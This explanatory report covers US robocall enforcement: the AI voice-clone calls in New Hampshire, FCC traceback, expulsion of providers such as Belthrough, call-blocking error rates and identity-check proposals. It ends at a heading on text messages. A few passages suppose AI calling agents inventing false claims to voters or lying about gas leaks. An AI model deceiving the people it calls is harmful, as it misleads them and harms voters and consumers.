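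The traceback led to the right person, but the penalties that followed have been much less certain. Kramer's acquittal does not cast doubt on the traceback, because he had admitted making the calls and the dispute was over whether they were a crime.

### The law on AI voices

The FCC penalized Kramer and Lingo without relying on any rule about AI. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the FCC did not accuse either of them of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US law on robocalls. It fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm. The cloned voice served as evidence of that intent. If Kramer had rented a number and displayed it honestly, the FCC would have needed a different legal basis for fining him.

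The robocall law could have applied to the New Hampshire calls because it restricts prerecorded as well as artificial voices. On 8 February 2024, during the investigation, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling covers current technologies that generate human voices, so it should apply to an AI agent that converses in a synthetic voice as well as to a recording. Political and other noncommercial calls to home landlines are exempt from the law's consent requirement, within limits that date from 1992, but such calls to mobile phones are not.

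In its August 2024 proposal, the FCC asked whether callers should have to disclose that a call is AI-generated, so that people know what they are consenting to. The December 2025 report to Congress mentions this only as a proposal. The law already requires callers to identify themselves at the start of an artificial or prerecorded message, but not to disclose that the voice is artificial.

A petition filed on 31 August 2026 would loosen the rules instead. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let all callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, in noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. Under the conditions the group offered, listed in the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a caller could ring each line at most three times in 30 days and would have to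 provide an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list.

The group argues that the current rules chill political speech, and that the FCC should treat messages to voters at least as favourably as it already treats calls about parcel deliveries. It also wants to reach voters in more languages. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez told Swenson that the change would bring "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Comments closed on 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections. The petition was still pending on 20 October, and the FCC appears not to have decided on it by early December.

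Granting it would not have made Kramer's calls legal, because the spoofing law would still apply. But it could make deceptive AI calls harder to trace. The Industry Traceback Group traces only traffic it considers fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and an AI call to a mobile phone can currently be unlawful just because the recipient didn't consent to it. Without that rule, someone would usually have to show that the call was deceptive or abusive, which requires knowing what the AI said.

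### Thousands of different conversations

Kramer's recipients all heard the same recording, so one voicemail was enough to show what the campaign was. A campaign run by an AI agent would be difficult to identify this way, because the agent can talk to thousands of people at once and say something different to each, and most recipients will have no recording of the conversation. In Swenson's article, Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that such a system could make false promises about a candidate or mislead voters with incomplete information. If each voter heard a different promise, journalists would have no single false message to expose, and voters who believed what they heard would have no reason to complain.

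Once somebody complains, the variety matters less, because traceback relies on routing records, not what the caller said. The growing number of live calls traced suggests that traceback works without a recording. If the agent makes all its calls from one account, tracing one call leads to a provider whose records should show the others. An operator can prevent this by spreading the calls over many accounts and providers, so that each traceback uncovers only part of the campaign.

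Proving a violation would take more work than finding the account. The FCC could infer Kramer's intent from his emails, his script and his choice of number. If an operator gave an agent only a general instruction to win votes and the agent made up false claims during the calls, the operator's emails might show no intent to deceive. Investigators would need the agent's instructions and transcripts, which a telephone company would not normally have.

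A traceback also doesn't show who holds them. In New Hampshire it ended at Life, Lingo's customer, and investigators needed a subpoena to get from Life to Kramer. ElevenLabs was not in the path of the calls. Pindrop, a voice-security company, identified ElevenLabs' software by analysing the recording, and the magician confirmed it. A conversational agent's seller, its model supplier and the person who writes its instructions may all be different. The 24-hour duty to answer applies to telephone companies, so investigators might again need subpoenas.

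Many separate operators would strain the system in another way. If 5,000 people each ran a copy of a harmful agent from their own phone account, tracing them all would take about as many tracebacks as the group started in all of 2024.

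## Expelling telephone companies that carry illegal calls

A traceback leads to a telephone company, and cutting that company off is usually easier than making a caller pay a fine. In 2024 the FCC issued only one fine, Kramer's, under the section of the Communications Act that covers robocalls and spoofing, and it told Congress that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any money under that section that year. The FCC can remove a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database without collecting a payment or receiving a reply from it. The FCC publishes an order, and other telephone companies must then refuse calls that come directly from the company named in it.

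### Belthrough's removal

In March 2025, Belthrough LLC, a provider with an address in Boulder, Colorado, updated its database filing, in which it promised under penalty of perjury to help the FCC stop illegal robocallers who used its service. According to the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026), the Industry Traceback Group investigated recorded calls in 2024 and 2025 that impersonated internet service providers. It found that Belthrough had originated some and acted as gateway provider for others. Belthrough said it had stopped the traffic behind two of the calls, but it named itself as the caller instead of a customer.

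The FCC's procedure for such companies has three steps. On 10 September 2025 its Enforcement Bureau sent Belthrough a notice of suspected illegal traffic, listing seven calls. A company that receives a notice has at least 14 days to investigate and report back. It must also block the listed traffic and anything substantially similar, unless it finds the calls were legal. Belthrough signed for the notice but never replied. At least nine more tracebacks then led to Belthrough, for calls in which the callers impersonated financial companies and border protection services. In the traceback records Belthrough wrote that "[t]he customer has been notified to limit that traffic".

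The second step is an initial determination order. The FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026), issued on 19 February, gave Belthrough 14 days to explain why other companies should not block all its traffic. The order also began the process of removing Belthrough from the database. Belthrough had promised to cooperate and then ignored the notice, so the Bureau treated its filing as wilfully deficient. For a wilful violation, the Bureau can remove a company after one warning instead of two.

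Belthrough did not reply to this either. On 12 March 2026 the Bureau took the third step and issued a combined final determination and removal order. The final determination gave companies that took calls directly from Belthrough 30 days to block all its traffic, but the removal order gave them two business days, which became the deadline in practice. Calls to 911 and other emergency numbers are exempt. Belthrough cannot file again unless two FCC bureaus consent.

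Removing Belthrough took 183 days from the first notice. Its two response periods made up 28 of those days. The longest gap was the 148 days the FCC took to issue its initial order after Belthrough missed its first deadline. A federal government shutdown that autumn may explain part of that delay.

Other cases have taken longer. Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, a hostile article in the trade press, quotes an analysis by Tom Walker, who investigated fraud for AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years. Walker found 49 providers that had each received more than five traceback requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and had reportedly failed to answer at least 85% of them. The FCC took two years on average to remove 31 of these providers, and the other 18 were still listed when Walker wrote, around the end of 2025. One of the removed companies,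 Chase Tech, had submitted a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its robocall prevention plan.

A removal order also depends on other companies obeying it. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a fine against Voxbeam Telecommunications for carrying traffic from a foreign provider that was not in the database. Removed filings don't appear in the public database, and the FCC has asked whether it should leave them visible and mark them "removed", so that other companies can see whose calls to refuse.

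Even a well-enforced order applies only to the telephone company. Belthrough never named the customer behind the calls, and the order does not prevent that customer from opening an account with another company.

### The mass removals of August 2025

Most removals have been for incomplete paperwork. New rules required every listed company to add information to its filing, including a plan for preventing illegal robocalls, by 26 February 2024. The FCC sent reminders in March, and in December it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay listed.

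The FCC removed the first 185 companies on 6 August 2025. It said they had also apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to support investigations (FCC, 2025). On 25 August it removed another 1,203 companies whose filings were still deficient (FCC, 2025). TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* notes that this was almost 17 months after the first warning. TransNexus calculated that the two rounds removed about 13.7% of all filings.

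An out-of-date form is weak evidence that a company carries illegal calls. Many of the 1,203 removed companies wanted to return, and the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026) describes "a large influx of outreach" from them. To limit disruption to their customers, the FCC provisionally reinstated some that had asked to return and had tried to correct their filings. In March 2026 it gave 35 of these reinstated companies 14 days to fix filings that were still deficient or face removal again. The 35 included Optus Networks, part of one of Australia's largest telephone companies, and what appears to be an insurance agency.

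The FCC does not appear to have published the total number of returns, so 35 is only a minimum. The database's growth since the removals gives a rough upper limit. TransNexus's percentage implies about 10,100 filings before the removals and 8,700 after. By April 2026 there were 10,872, about 2,100 more. Some of the increase must be new companies, and in February the FCC reminded mobile brands that resell other companies' service that they too must file. Still, within eight months the database was larger than before the removals.

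The FCC has removed few companies since the two rounds in August 2025. Those rounds account for 1,388 of the just over 1,400 removals from January 2025 to July 2026. *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (Sandberg, 2026) reports another 14 removals on 2 September 2026.

### Calls, complaints and losses

The call-analytics firm YouMail counted 52.8 billion US robocalls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, a fall of less than 1% in the year of the mass removals. In April 2026 it counted 4.2 billion, slightly below the 2025 monthly average of about 4.4 billion. Many of these calls were lawful, so the total could stay level while the number of illegal calls rose or fell.

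Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the national Do Not Call list, are well below their 2017 peak but rose in 2025. Commsrisk reports that robocall complaints doubled between December 2024 and September 2025, though comparing two single months can mislead. The FCC receives far fewer complaints but sorts them by type of alleged violation, and one complaint can count under more than one type.

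| Year | Artificial or recorded voices, autodialled calls, junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

Spoofing complaints fell by almost half between 2021 and 2024, while complaints about unwanted sales calls rose by 26% in 2024. One possible reason is that callers now rent numbers instead of faking them. Walker examined 1.77 million FTC complaints and found that 74% were about numbers assigned to 23 telephone companies, which appear to control only 19% of assigned numbers. If most callers were inventing numbers at random, the complaints would be spread more evenly. But spoofers who favoured those companies' numbers would produce the same pattern.

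Fraud losses may be moving in a different direction from call volumes, because a caller who talks one person out of their savings does more harm than a thousand ignored automated voicemails. Commsrisk says Americans are losing increasing amounts to fraud that begins with a phone call, and warns against assuming that losses rise and fall with the number of scam calls.

The effect of removals is hard to isolate in any of these figures. Complaints depend on what people notice and report, and calls that carriers block produce none. Losses depend on how persuasive the scams are and how many victims come forward. Call signing, blocking software and callers' methods also changed over the same years, and there is no similar country without removals for comparison. A better test would measure how soon particular calling campaigns reappeared through another provider after the FCC removed theirs. The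 Industry Traceback Group probably has much of the necessary data, but its quarterly public reports stopped after 2024.

### The cost of a new name

Even if removal stops all of a company's traffic, its owner may be able to start again under another name. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three companies had different names but the same staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC is also looking into "dummy" filings that belong to no working company. Owners may be keeping these as spares in case the FCC removes their other filings.

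An expelled provider needs little money to start again. The FCC describes internet-based providers that operate with minimal staff, rented servers and virtual offices. Wholesale calls to US mobiles cost less than a cent per minute, and many providers bill in six-second units, so a million six-second calls cost less than $1,000. In 2024, 275 providers appeared in tracebacks for the first time, up from 270 in 2023. The FCC thinks the ease of setting up a provider may explain the increase, although some of the 275 may be older companies that had not come up in a traceback before.

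An owner who cares only about money will carry on as long as

daily profit × days before removal > cost of a new identity.

The cost of setting up a provider includes registering a company, filing in the database, and persuading another provider to accept its calls. Suppose, using invented figures, that this costs $5,000 and illegal traffic earns the owner $500 a day. The owner recovers the cost in 10 days. If removal takes 183 days, as it did for Belthrough, the owner takes in $91,500, for a profit of $86,500. The 183 days start at the FCC's notice, so counting from the first illegal call would make the profit larger.

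The next table shows how quickly the FCC would have to act to make a new identity unprofitable.

| Cost of a new identity | Days to recover it at $500 a day | Days to recover it at $5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 | 1 |
| $25,000 | 50 | 5 |
| $105,000 | 210 | 21 |

If an identity cost $5,000, the FCC would have to remove even the smaller business within 10 days to keep it from profiting, and that is before the deadline for answering the first notice. If the identity cost $105,000, the smaller business would lose money even if the FCC removed it as slowly as it removed Belthrough. The larger business would still profit unless the FCC removed it within three weeks.

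*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models the same problem in online communities, where people deal repeatedly with strangers and can change their names for free. A bad reputation is little punishment for someone who can discard it. The community can protect itself by distrusting all newcomers until they have earned a good record, but this also penalizes honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies, entry fees and identifiers that a person can obtain only once.

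### Proposals to raise the cost

The FCC's two main proposals of 2026 would make a new identity more expensive and give its owner less time to profit from it. Neither appears to have become a rule by early December.

The first, from July, concerns the database itself. Filing is currently free, because a $100 annual fee that the FCC has already approved is not yet in force. A fee that small would hardly change the calculation above. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) asks whether each company should have to provide a bond or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says this would ensure that companies in the database are "more than hollow shell companies".

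A bond deters an owner only to the extent that the owner expects to lose it. If the FCC collected half the time, a $100,000 bond would add $50,000 to the expected cost of a new identity. The FCC mentions drawing on a letter of credit for court-ordered penalties and asks when else it could do so. The answer matters because the FCC has gone a year without collecting anything. Even if the FCC never drew on a letter, the requirement might still help, because a bank would check the applicant first and an owner starting again would need a new letter each time.

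Honest small companies would have to pay too. The FCC suggests exempting companies that have operated for three years, which resembles the period of distrust in Friedman and Resnick's model. But if an old filing is enough to prove three years of operation, the exemption would make old dummy filings more valuable. The FCC asks what evidence of operation it should require.

The July proposal would also let FCC staff hold back a new filing if, for example, it shared an address or an owner with a removed company, or if its robocall plan closely matched an unrelated company's. Comparing plans will be less useful now that a language model can write a different one for every filing. For serious violations, the time to respond before removal would fall from 10 days to five. The FCC also asks about suspending companies during an investigation, removing the worst at a few days' notice without first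 giving them a chance to respond, and barring individual owners and managers. A ban on a person is harder to escape than a ban on a company, provided the FCC knows who the person is.

Providers must already take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies sending them calls directly, known as upstream providers, aren't using them to carry large amounts of illegal traffic. The FCC's earlier proposal, from May, would specify those steps. A provider would have to collect detailed information from each upstream company, verify it, check the company's compliance with FCC rules and monitor its traffic. It would also have to refuse or end service if the company was, or was likely to be, a source of illegal calls. The starting point for fines would be $2,500 per call.

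This could achieve more than a bond. At a cent per minute, a provider would need to carry 250,000 minutes of calls to take in enough to cover one such fine. The provider could also drop a suspicious company without waiting months for an FCC order. A downstream provider with a real business is more likely than a shell company to pay a fine, because it has assets and customers to lose.

The objection is that a provider sees where calls come from but usually doesn't hear them. In 2023 the FCC declined to punish providers for traffic that they "knew or should have known" was illegal, because it considered the standard unrealistic and feared it would disrupt the market. It has now reopened the question. If the penalties are high and the standard is vague, a large provider's safest course may be to refuse small companies altogether.

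### Access to numbers

Control over the supply of telephone numbers matters more if Walker is right that most scammers rent theirs. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) required every VoIP provider that gets numbers directly from the national administrator to certify that it complies with robocall, public safety and national security rules. Until then, only new applicants had to certify this. The agency also asked how to restrict access to numbers for companies on its Covered List, which names suppliers it considers a national security risk. That month it also ordered Hong Kong-based units of China Mobile and China Unicom, and China Telecom Global, to explain why they should remain in the database.

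The vote of 19 November 2026 continued this policy by barring several Chinese firms from direct access to US numbers, a narrower sanction than removal from the database. Companies without direct access can often get numbers through resellers, sometimes through several levels of them, and the FCC notes that a VoIP provider doesn't need direct access to carry calls in the US. Before the vote, Commsrisk called the earlier threats against the Chinese companies politicised, since the FCC had overlooked hundreds of other deficient filings. Even if the security concerns are sound, excluding well-known foreign carriers does little to stop small US companies that can change their names.

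### If the caller is an AI agent

Suppose Belthrough's unnamed customer had been running an AI agent. To replace its provider, the operator would only have to pay for an account with another one, which usually costs far less than setting up a new telephone company. An identified company whose provider loses its listing would have to move its agent's calls, and might lose a few days' service. The FCC proposes requiring removed providers to warn their customers. A platform customer with a clean record could also switch providers. A hidden operator could open the next account under another false name, unless the new provider checked carefully.

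Removing a provider might work better against distributed operators. If a thousand people ran copies of a harmful agent through the same small provider, one order would interrupt all the copies without anyone tracing each owner. Determined owners would find another provider, but some others would probably not bother.

If the copies used a large provider, the FCC could hardly remove it. Commsrisk analyzed the old quarterly reports and found a long rise in illegal calls traced to the big mobile networks, but expelling one of those networks would cut off millions of lawful customers. The same would be true of a calling platform that thousands of businesses rely on for their own agents. The FCC has to use fines and settlements against companies of that size, as it did with Lingo.

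## Lawful calls blocked by mistake, and callers who need anonymity

When the FCC expels a telephone company, the company's lawful customers lose service until they find another provider. Blocking individual calls is more selective, but the terminating provider has to judge each call before anyone speaks, and it will sometimes block one from a pharmacy or a school. It would make fewer mistakes if it knew more about who was calling, but the necessary identity checks could shut out people with good reasons to keep their names out of a phone company's records.

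### How a provider decides to block a call

Some blocking is compulsory. A do-not-originate list contains numbers that should never place a call. Since 15 December 2025, according to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes Eighth Robocall R&O Effective Date in Federal Register* (2025), voice providers have had to block calls that show a number on such a list. The current rules, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, allow four kinds of number on it:

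- numbers used only for incoming calls, if the holder has asked for blocking
- invalid numbers
- numbers that the national administrator has not given to any provider
- numbers that a provider holds but nobody uses

Each provider chooses its own list, which must include the obvious numbers but may leave out others. Somos, the numbering administrator, wanted the FCC to make providers cover all four groups. It said that about 70% of ten-digit combinations belong to no carrier and should never originate a call. The FCC declined in its *Eighth Report and Order* (2025), partly because some providers' equipment cannot handle such a long list. Unused numbers can also be assigned to new customers at any time, and a provider with an out-of-date list would block those customers' calls.

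These lists should cause few mistakes, because lawful callers have almost no reason to show such numbers. But they do not stop a scammer who rents a number or copies one that is in use. For those calls, terminating providers rely on analytics software that checks for suspicious calling patterns. It typically uses the number of calls a number makes, how long they last, how often people report the number, and the attestation. Depending on the result, the provider can deliver the call normally, deliver it with a warning label, or block it.

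The FCC permits this kind of blocking but does not require it. A provider may block calls without giving the recipient a choice if they fit a pattern that is "highly likely to be illegal". The provider must reach that conclusion before it starts blocking, have people oversee the system, and tell its customers that it blocks calls. It must also stop once it knows the calls are probably lawful. Providers can also offer blocking programmes that customers may join or leave, and these can screen out lawful but unwanted calls too.

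To the terminating provider, a lawful campaign can look much like a scam. Suppose the heating company's agent calls 2,000 customers each October about furnace inspections, and most hang up within seconds. The provider sees a burst of short calls from one number to people who never call it back.

The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) on call signing summarises the special protections for emergency calls. Providers must never block a 911 call unless they know "without a doubt" that it is unlawful. They must also make all reasonable efforts to let through calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers.

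For other calls, the rules give providers more reason to block too much than too little. The FCC can fine a provider that lets through a call it had to block. But a provider is not liable under the Communications Act or the FCC's rules for blocking a lawful call by mistake if it met the conditions for analytics blocking or was carrying out an FCC notice about illegal traffic. Customers may complain or leave, but only if they find out that they missed calls they wanted.

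### Discovering and correcting a mistake

A caller whose lawful call is blocked by mistake should first find out that it was blocked. From 25 March 2026, providers had to return a code called 603+ when their analytics blocked a call on an internet-based network, according to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes Eighth Robocall R&O in Federal Register* (2025). An ordinary 603 code can also mean that the recipient declined the call, so the new code makes the block clear. Every company in the call's path must pass it back. However, older networks use a different code, and a company that converts it for an internet link may turn it into a plain 603, leaving the caller unable to tell a block from a refusal.

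The terminating provider must have a contact point for complaints about blocking and must report on the status of a dispute within 24 hours. It cannot charge for a complaint made in good faith. If it agrees that it should not have blocked the calls, it must promptly stop blocking them.

For the heating company, this procedure has gaps. The code goes back to the calling platform, where the call originated, so the company depends on the platform to notice the code and pass it on. If several terminating providers block the number, the company has to complain to each. Warning labels are harder to detect because the code requirement covers only blocked calls. A company whose calls are marked as spam may notice only that fewer people answer.

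A customer in a blocking programme can ask the provider for a free list of the calls it blocked in the previous 28 days, and the provider must supply it within three business days. This right applies only to programmes that customers can join or leave. If a provider blocks a hospital's call under the rule that gives customers no choice, it does not have to give the patient a list, and the patient may never know that the hospital rang.

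Mistaken blocks may also affect callers for longer than correct ones, because a scammer can abandon a number as soon as providers start blocking it. The heating company has printed its number on invoices and furnaces, so it has to win the dispute or tell thousands of customers about a new number.

### How often providers get it wrong

The FCC, the industry and academic researchers do not appear to have published a reliable estimate of how many lawful calls US providers block. Figures on the harm from unwanted calls that get through are easier to find. The FCC cites the Federal Trade Commission's figure of $1,480 for the median loss to phone fraud in 2023, and an estimate by Hiya, a call-protection company, that the average US consumer receives 13 spam or fraud calls a month.

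The rate of mistaken blocks is hard to measure because a provider that blocks a call never learns what the caller would have said. Complaints reveal some errors, but callers do not complain about blocks they do not notice or do not think worth disputing. Providers could measure the rate better by contacting the callers behind a random sample of blocked calls and checking who they were. They have the records to do this, but the blocking rules do not require them to publish any results.

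Direct measurements are lacking, but TransNexus's figures for August 2026 can at least show what a crude rule would do. The table applies those percentages to 10,000 arriving calls. The last column shows how many other calls a provider would block for each robocall it stopped if it refused every call at a given level.

| Level | Calls | Robocalls | Other calls | Other calls per robocall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
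| A | 3,380 | 54 | 3,326 | 62 |
| B | 570 | 22 | 548 | 25 |
| C | 800 | 62 | 738 | 12 |

Refusing every C-level call would stop 62 of the 138 signed robocalls, or 45%. Refusing B-level calls as well would stop another 22, but would block about twice as many other calls for each robocall stopped. The table leaves out unsigned calls and about 730 signed calls that the published shares for the three levels do not account for.

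Some of the 62 robocalls may have been lawful, like the flight updates and power-cut notices that the Congressional Research Service lists, and some of the 738 other calls may have been scams by live callers, so these figures don't measure how many decisions were right or wrong.

The attestation is much more useful when combined with the signer's record. Among the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls, 69% of C-level calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-level calls overall. A provider that blocked only the C-level calls signed by those ten companies would stop about two robocalls for each blocked call that wasn't a robocall. It would still block some innocent callers, who may not know that their telephone company has a bad record.

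### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the time if harmful calls are rare. Let *p* be the share of calls or requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful ones that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Then

share of blocks that are mistakes = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*].

Suppose AI agents make a million requests, which could be calls, messages or visits to websites, and 1% of them are harmful. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones would stop 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests, but also 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so 69% of its 28,800 blocks would be mistakes.

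The next table keeps the same filter and changes only the share of requests that are harmful.

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

Mistaken blocks outnumber correct ones when less than about 2.2% of requests are harmful. So a filter developed on a notorious provider's traffic, where half the calls may be scams, could perform badly on an ordinary provider's customers. Nobody knows what share of AI agents' requests is harmful, and it probably varies widely between channels.

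Catching more harmful requests would barely reduce the share of blocks that are mistaken. If 1% of requests are harmful, the filter would still be wrong in 66% of its blocks even if it caught all of them. Blocking fewer harmless requests would help far more. To bring mistakes down to a tenth of all blocks, the filter could block only about 0.1% of harmless requests, a twentieth of the original rate.

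A filter can be worth using even if a high share of its blocks are mistakes. In the 1% example, it blocks 2.2 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it does more good than harm if a harmful request causes, on average, more than 2.2 times the damage of a mistaken block. A fraud that takes someone's savings easily does that much more damage than a delayed furnace inspection. The case for the filter is much less clear if it stops a hospital from reaching a patient.

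The average error rate also doesn't show how the mistakes are spread among callers. If 1,000 lawful agents each make 990 requests, a 2% error rate could mean that every agent loses about 20 requests, which most operators would barely notice, or that 20 agents lose all of theirs. Phone filters tend to produce the second result because they block calls based on phone numbers and calling patterns, and a company's calls usually share both.

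### The proposal to identify every customer

A provider that knows its customers has less need to guess from their calling patterns whether their calls are lawful. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) on customer checks, adopted on 30 April, asks whether originating providers should collect a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and another telephone number from every new or renewing customer before allowing any calls. It also asks whether providers should verify these details with documents such as a copy of the customer's ID, and keep the records for four years after the customer leaves. High-volume customers would also have to state what they intend to use the service for.

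The FCC has asked for comment on these requirements but has not formally proposed them. It has, however, proposed fines starting at $2,500 per call for providers that fail to know their customers.

The identity checks are modeled on those in banking, where US banks must collect similar details before they open an account and keep them for five years after it closes. The FCC expects that the checks would deter some scammers and make the rest easier to find. In a statement published as *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC's chairman says a year of investigations has shown that some originating providers do too little to vet customers.

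When investigators asked the provider Belthrough about its traffic, it named itself as the caller. Under the new rule, it would have needed a file on whoever was behind the calls. But a company that ignores FCC orders may ignore a record-keeping rule too. The rule would probably have more effect on providers that are careless but want to stay in business.

False identity documents are the obvious way to evade the checks. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), joined by four other consumer groups, argue that the checks would still be useful. A criminal would have to pay for a convincing false identity, risk heavier penalties for using it, and lose the service when the provider found out. The same reasoning applies to telephone companies that return under new names.

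The centre also wants providers to ask what traffic a customer expects to send, then investigate if the real traffic differs. This could help with AI agents. If the heating company has said it will make 2,000 inspection calls in October, the platform has reason to let those calls through, and to ask questions if the agent makes 50,000 in March. Comparing expected and actual traffic would not reveal that the agent had started to lie about gas leaks.

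As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Even if it does, customers might not notice a change for some time, because the FCC suggests waiting six months after the White House budget office approves the paperwork.

### Prepaid phones and people in hiding

Many people in the US buy prepaid mobile service without showing identification, because the phone company has no bill to collect later. The FCC's questions cover these customers too. On 27 July 2026 two privacy organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, sent the agency a joint letter, *FNPRM on Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), opposing compulsory identity documents for all subscribers. Eighteen organisations signed it, although Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026)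 counted 16 in August.

The letter says someone fleeing an abusive partner "should not have to create a record that leads back to their door". It makes the same argument for whistleblowers and trafficking survivors. Other people would lose service because they cannot meet the requirements. Homeless people may have no physical address, and many people on low incomes have no second phone number.

The records would also be a target for thieves. According to the letter, a breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people, and one at AT&T in 2024 exposed the call and text records of about 110 million subscribers. Thousands of smaller providers, many with little money for security, would have to hold such documents for years.

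Techdirt's article, which is openly hostile to the FCC's leadership, argues that the proposal's real purpose is surveillance, including by immigration authorities. There is little evidence of a hidden motive, but police access is one of the FCC's stated aims. The agency says that accurate customer records would help police who subpoena them, and asks whether the checks could also help investigations of trafficking, espionage and other crimes that involve no illegal calls.

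The letter's signatories also doubt that the checks would stop many scams, since the most harmful operations already use stolen identities and foreign intermediaries. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the mandate would "do little to stop the sophisticated scam operations it claims to target". This objection is strongest for prepaid phones bought one at a time. The letter notes that FCC enforcement has targeted VoIP companies, gateway providers and bulk operators. The FCC is proposing a remedy for prepaid phones while still asking how much criminals use prepaid service for illegal calls.

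Identity checks can also flag lawful callers by mistake. The FCC thinks "red flags" such as a recently created email address or a virtual office given as a physical address should prompt closer checks. It also asks whether to reject PO boxes and mail-forwarding addresses. According to Android Authority, Belle Torek of the National Network to End Domestic Violence told the agency that survivors often change their phone numbers, open new email accounts and use PO boxes or mail forwarding to avoid being followed. A provider that treated these as signs of fraud would question some of its most vulnerable customers more than anyone else.

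As a compromise, the National Consumer Law Center proposes requiring identification for VoIP service, for mobile contracts that customers pay after use, and for bulk purchases of prepaid lines, but not for a single prepaid phone from a shop. Companies that bill after use already tend to check customers' credit, so a formal rule would change little for them. The centre sees most of the danger in VoIP, because it lets callers place many calls at once and show false numbers cheaply.

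The centre says that requiring identification for VoIP would still leave everyone a private way to communicate, because VoIP customers have broadband and can use apps such as Signal. But Signal users can call only other Signal users. Someone who needs to call a court or a landlord's office anonymously would still need a prepaid phone, so the compromise depends on keeping those phones available without ID. If they stay available, the compromise seems better than a universal rule, because it would put the checks where mass calling is easiest and avoid most of the harm that the privacy groups describe.

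A caller can also hide a number from the recipient without hiding from the telephone company. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a domestic violence shelter that conceals its number. The shelter's provider can still identify the shelter and answer a lawful request from investigators. This arrangement could work for many AI agents, but it does not help a person whose abuser has a friend at the phone company or access to leaked records.

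### Who would lose if providers blocked AI agents by default

US law already requires consent for most artificial-voice calls to mobile phones. A provider could go further and refuse all calls from AI agents unless the recipient had asked for them, but the data sent with a call would not help it identify these calls.

If providers relied on callers to declare their agents, they would block honest callers, such as the heating company, and miss hidden operators, who would declare nothing. If providers analysed the sound instead, they would have to listen to private conversations. They would also block people who use a synthetic voice because they cannot speak.

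Disabled people could lose the most from mistaken blocking. Someone who can no longer speak might type what they want to say and have software speak it, or ask an agent to ring the doctor and make an appointment. The FCC recognised such uses in its August 2024 proposal on AI calls. According to its report to Congress, the proposal aimed to protect consumers from fraud while removing obstacles to AI that improves disabled people's access to the telephone network.

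Relay services, which connect people with hearing or speech disabilities to other telephone users, are a useful precedent. Their providers generally may not refuse calls, but in 2025 the FCC clarified that they must block numbers on a do-not-originate list, like every other provider. That rule depends on the number displayed, not on the voice or the person using it.

Blocking would also harm people who receive automated calls. A patient who never thought to approve the pharmacy's agent would miss a prescription reminder. Large companies could ask their customers for permission and employ staff to dispute blocks. A person whose agent makes two calls a month has no such staff and makes too few calls to build a good record with the filters.

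An accessibility program might also have thousands of lawful distributed operators, each running a separate copy. If a few people used the program for fraud and a filter learned to recognise the program's calling pattern or voice, all the other users could lose service, and each would have to complain separately to get it back.

A provider could avoid much of this by applying the default block only to accounts that place many calls, and lifting it once the customer proves its identity. A person who uses an agent to call the doctor would stay below the limit and not need to show ID. The heating company would have to register, which it can easily do. An operator could try to evade the limit by spreading harmful calls over many small accounts, so the limit would work only if providers could tell when accounts had the same operator.

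## Text messages, sender registers and SIM farms

If phone companies block an AI agent's calls, its operator can switch it to text messages. Nobody signs a text the way an originating provider signs a call. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC declined to require authentication for texts because it found the available methods preliminary. Regulators have concentrated on the name or number a text displays. Singapore and Australia keep registers of sender names, while the US relies on industry vetting and lists of blocked numbers. Of the three, Singapore has published the most data on how scams changed afterwards.

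### Checking the sender's name or number

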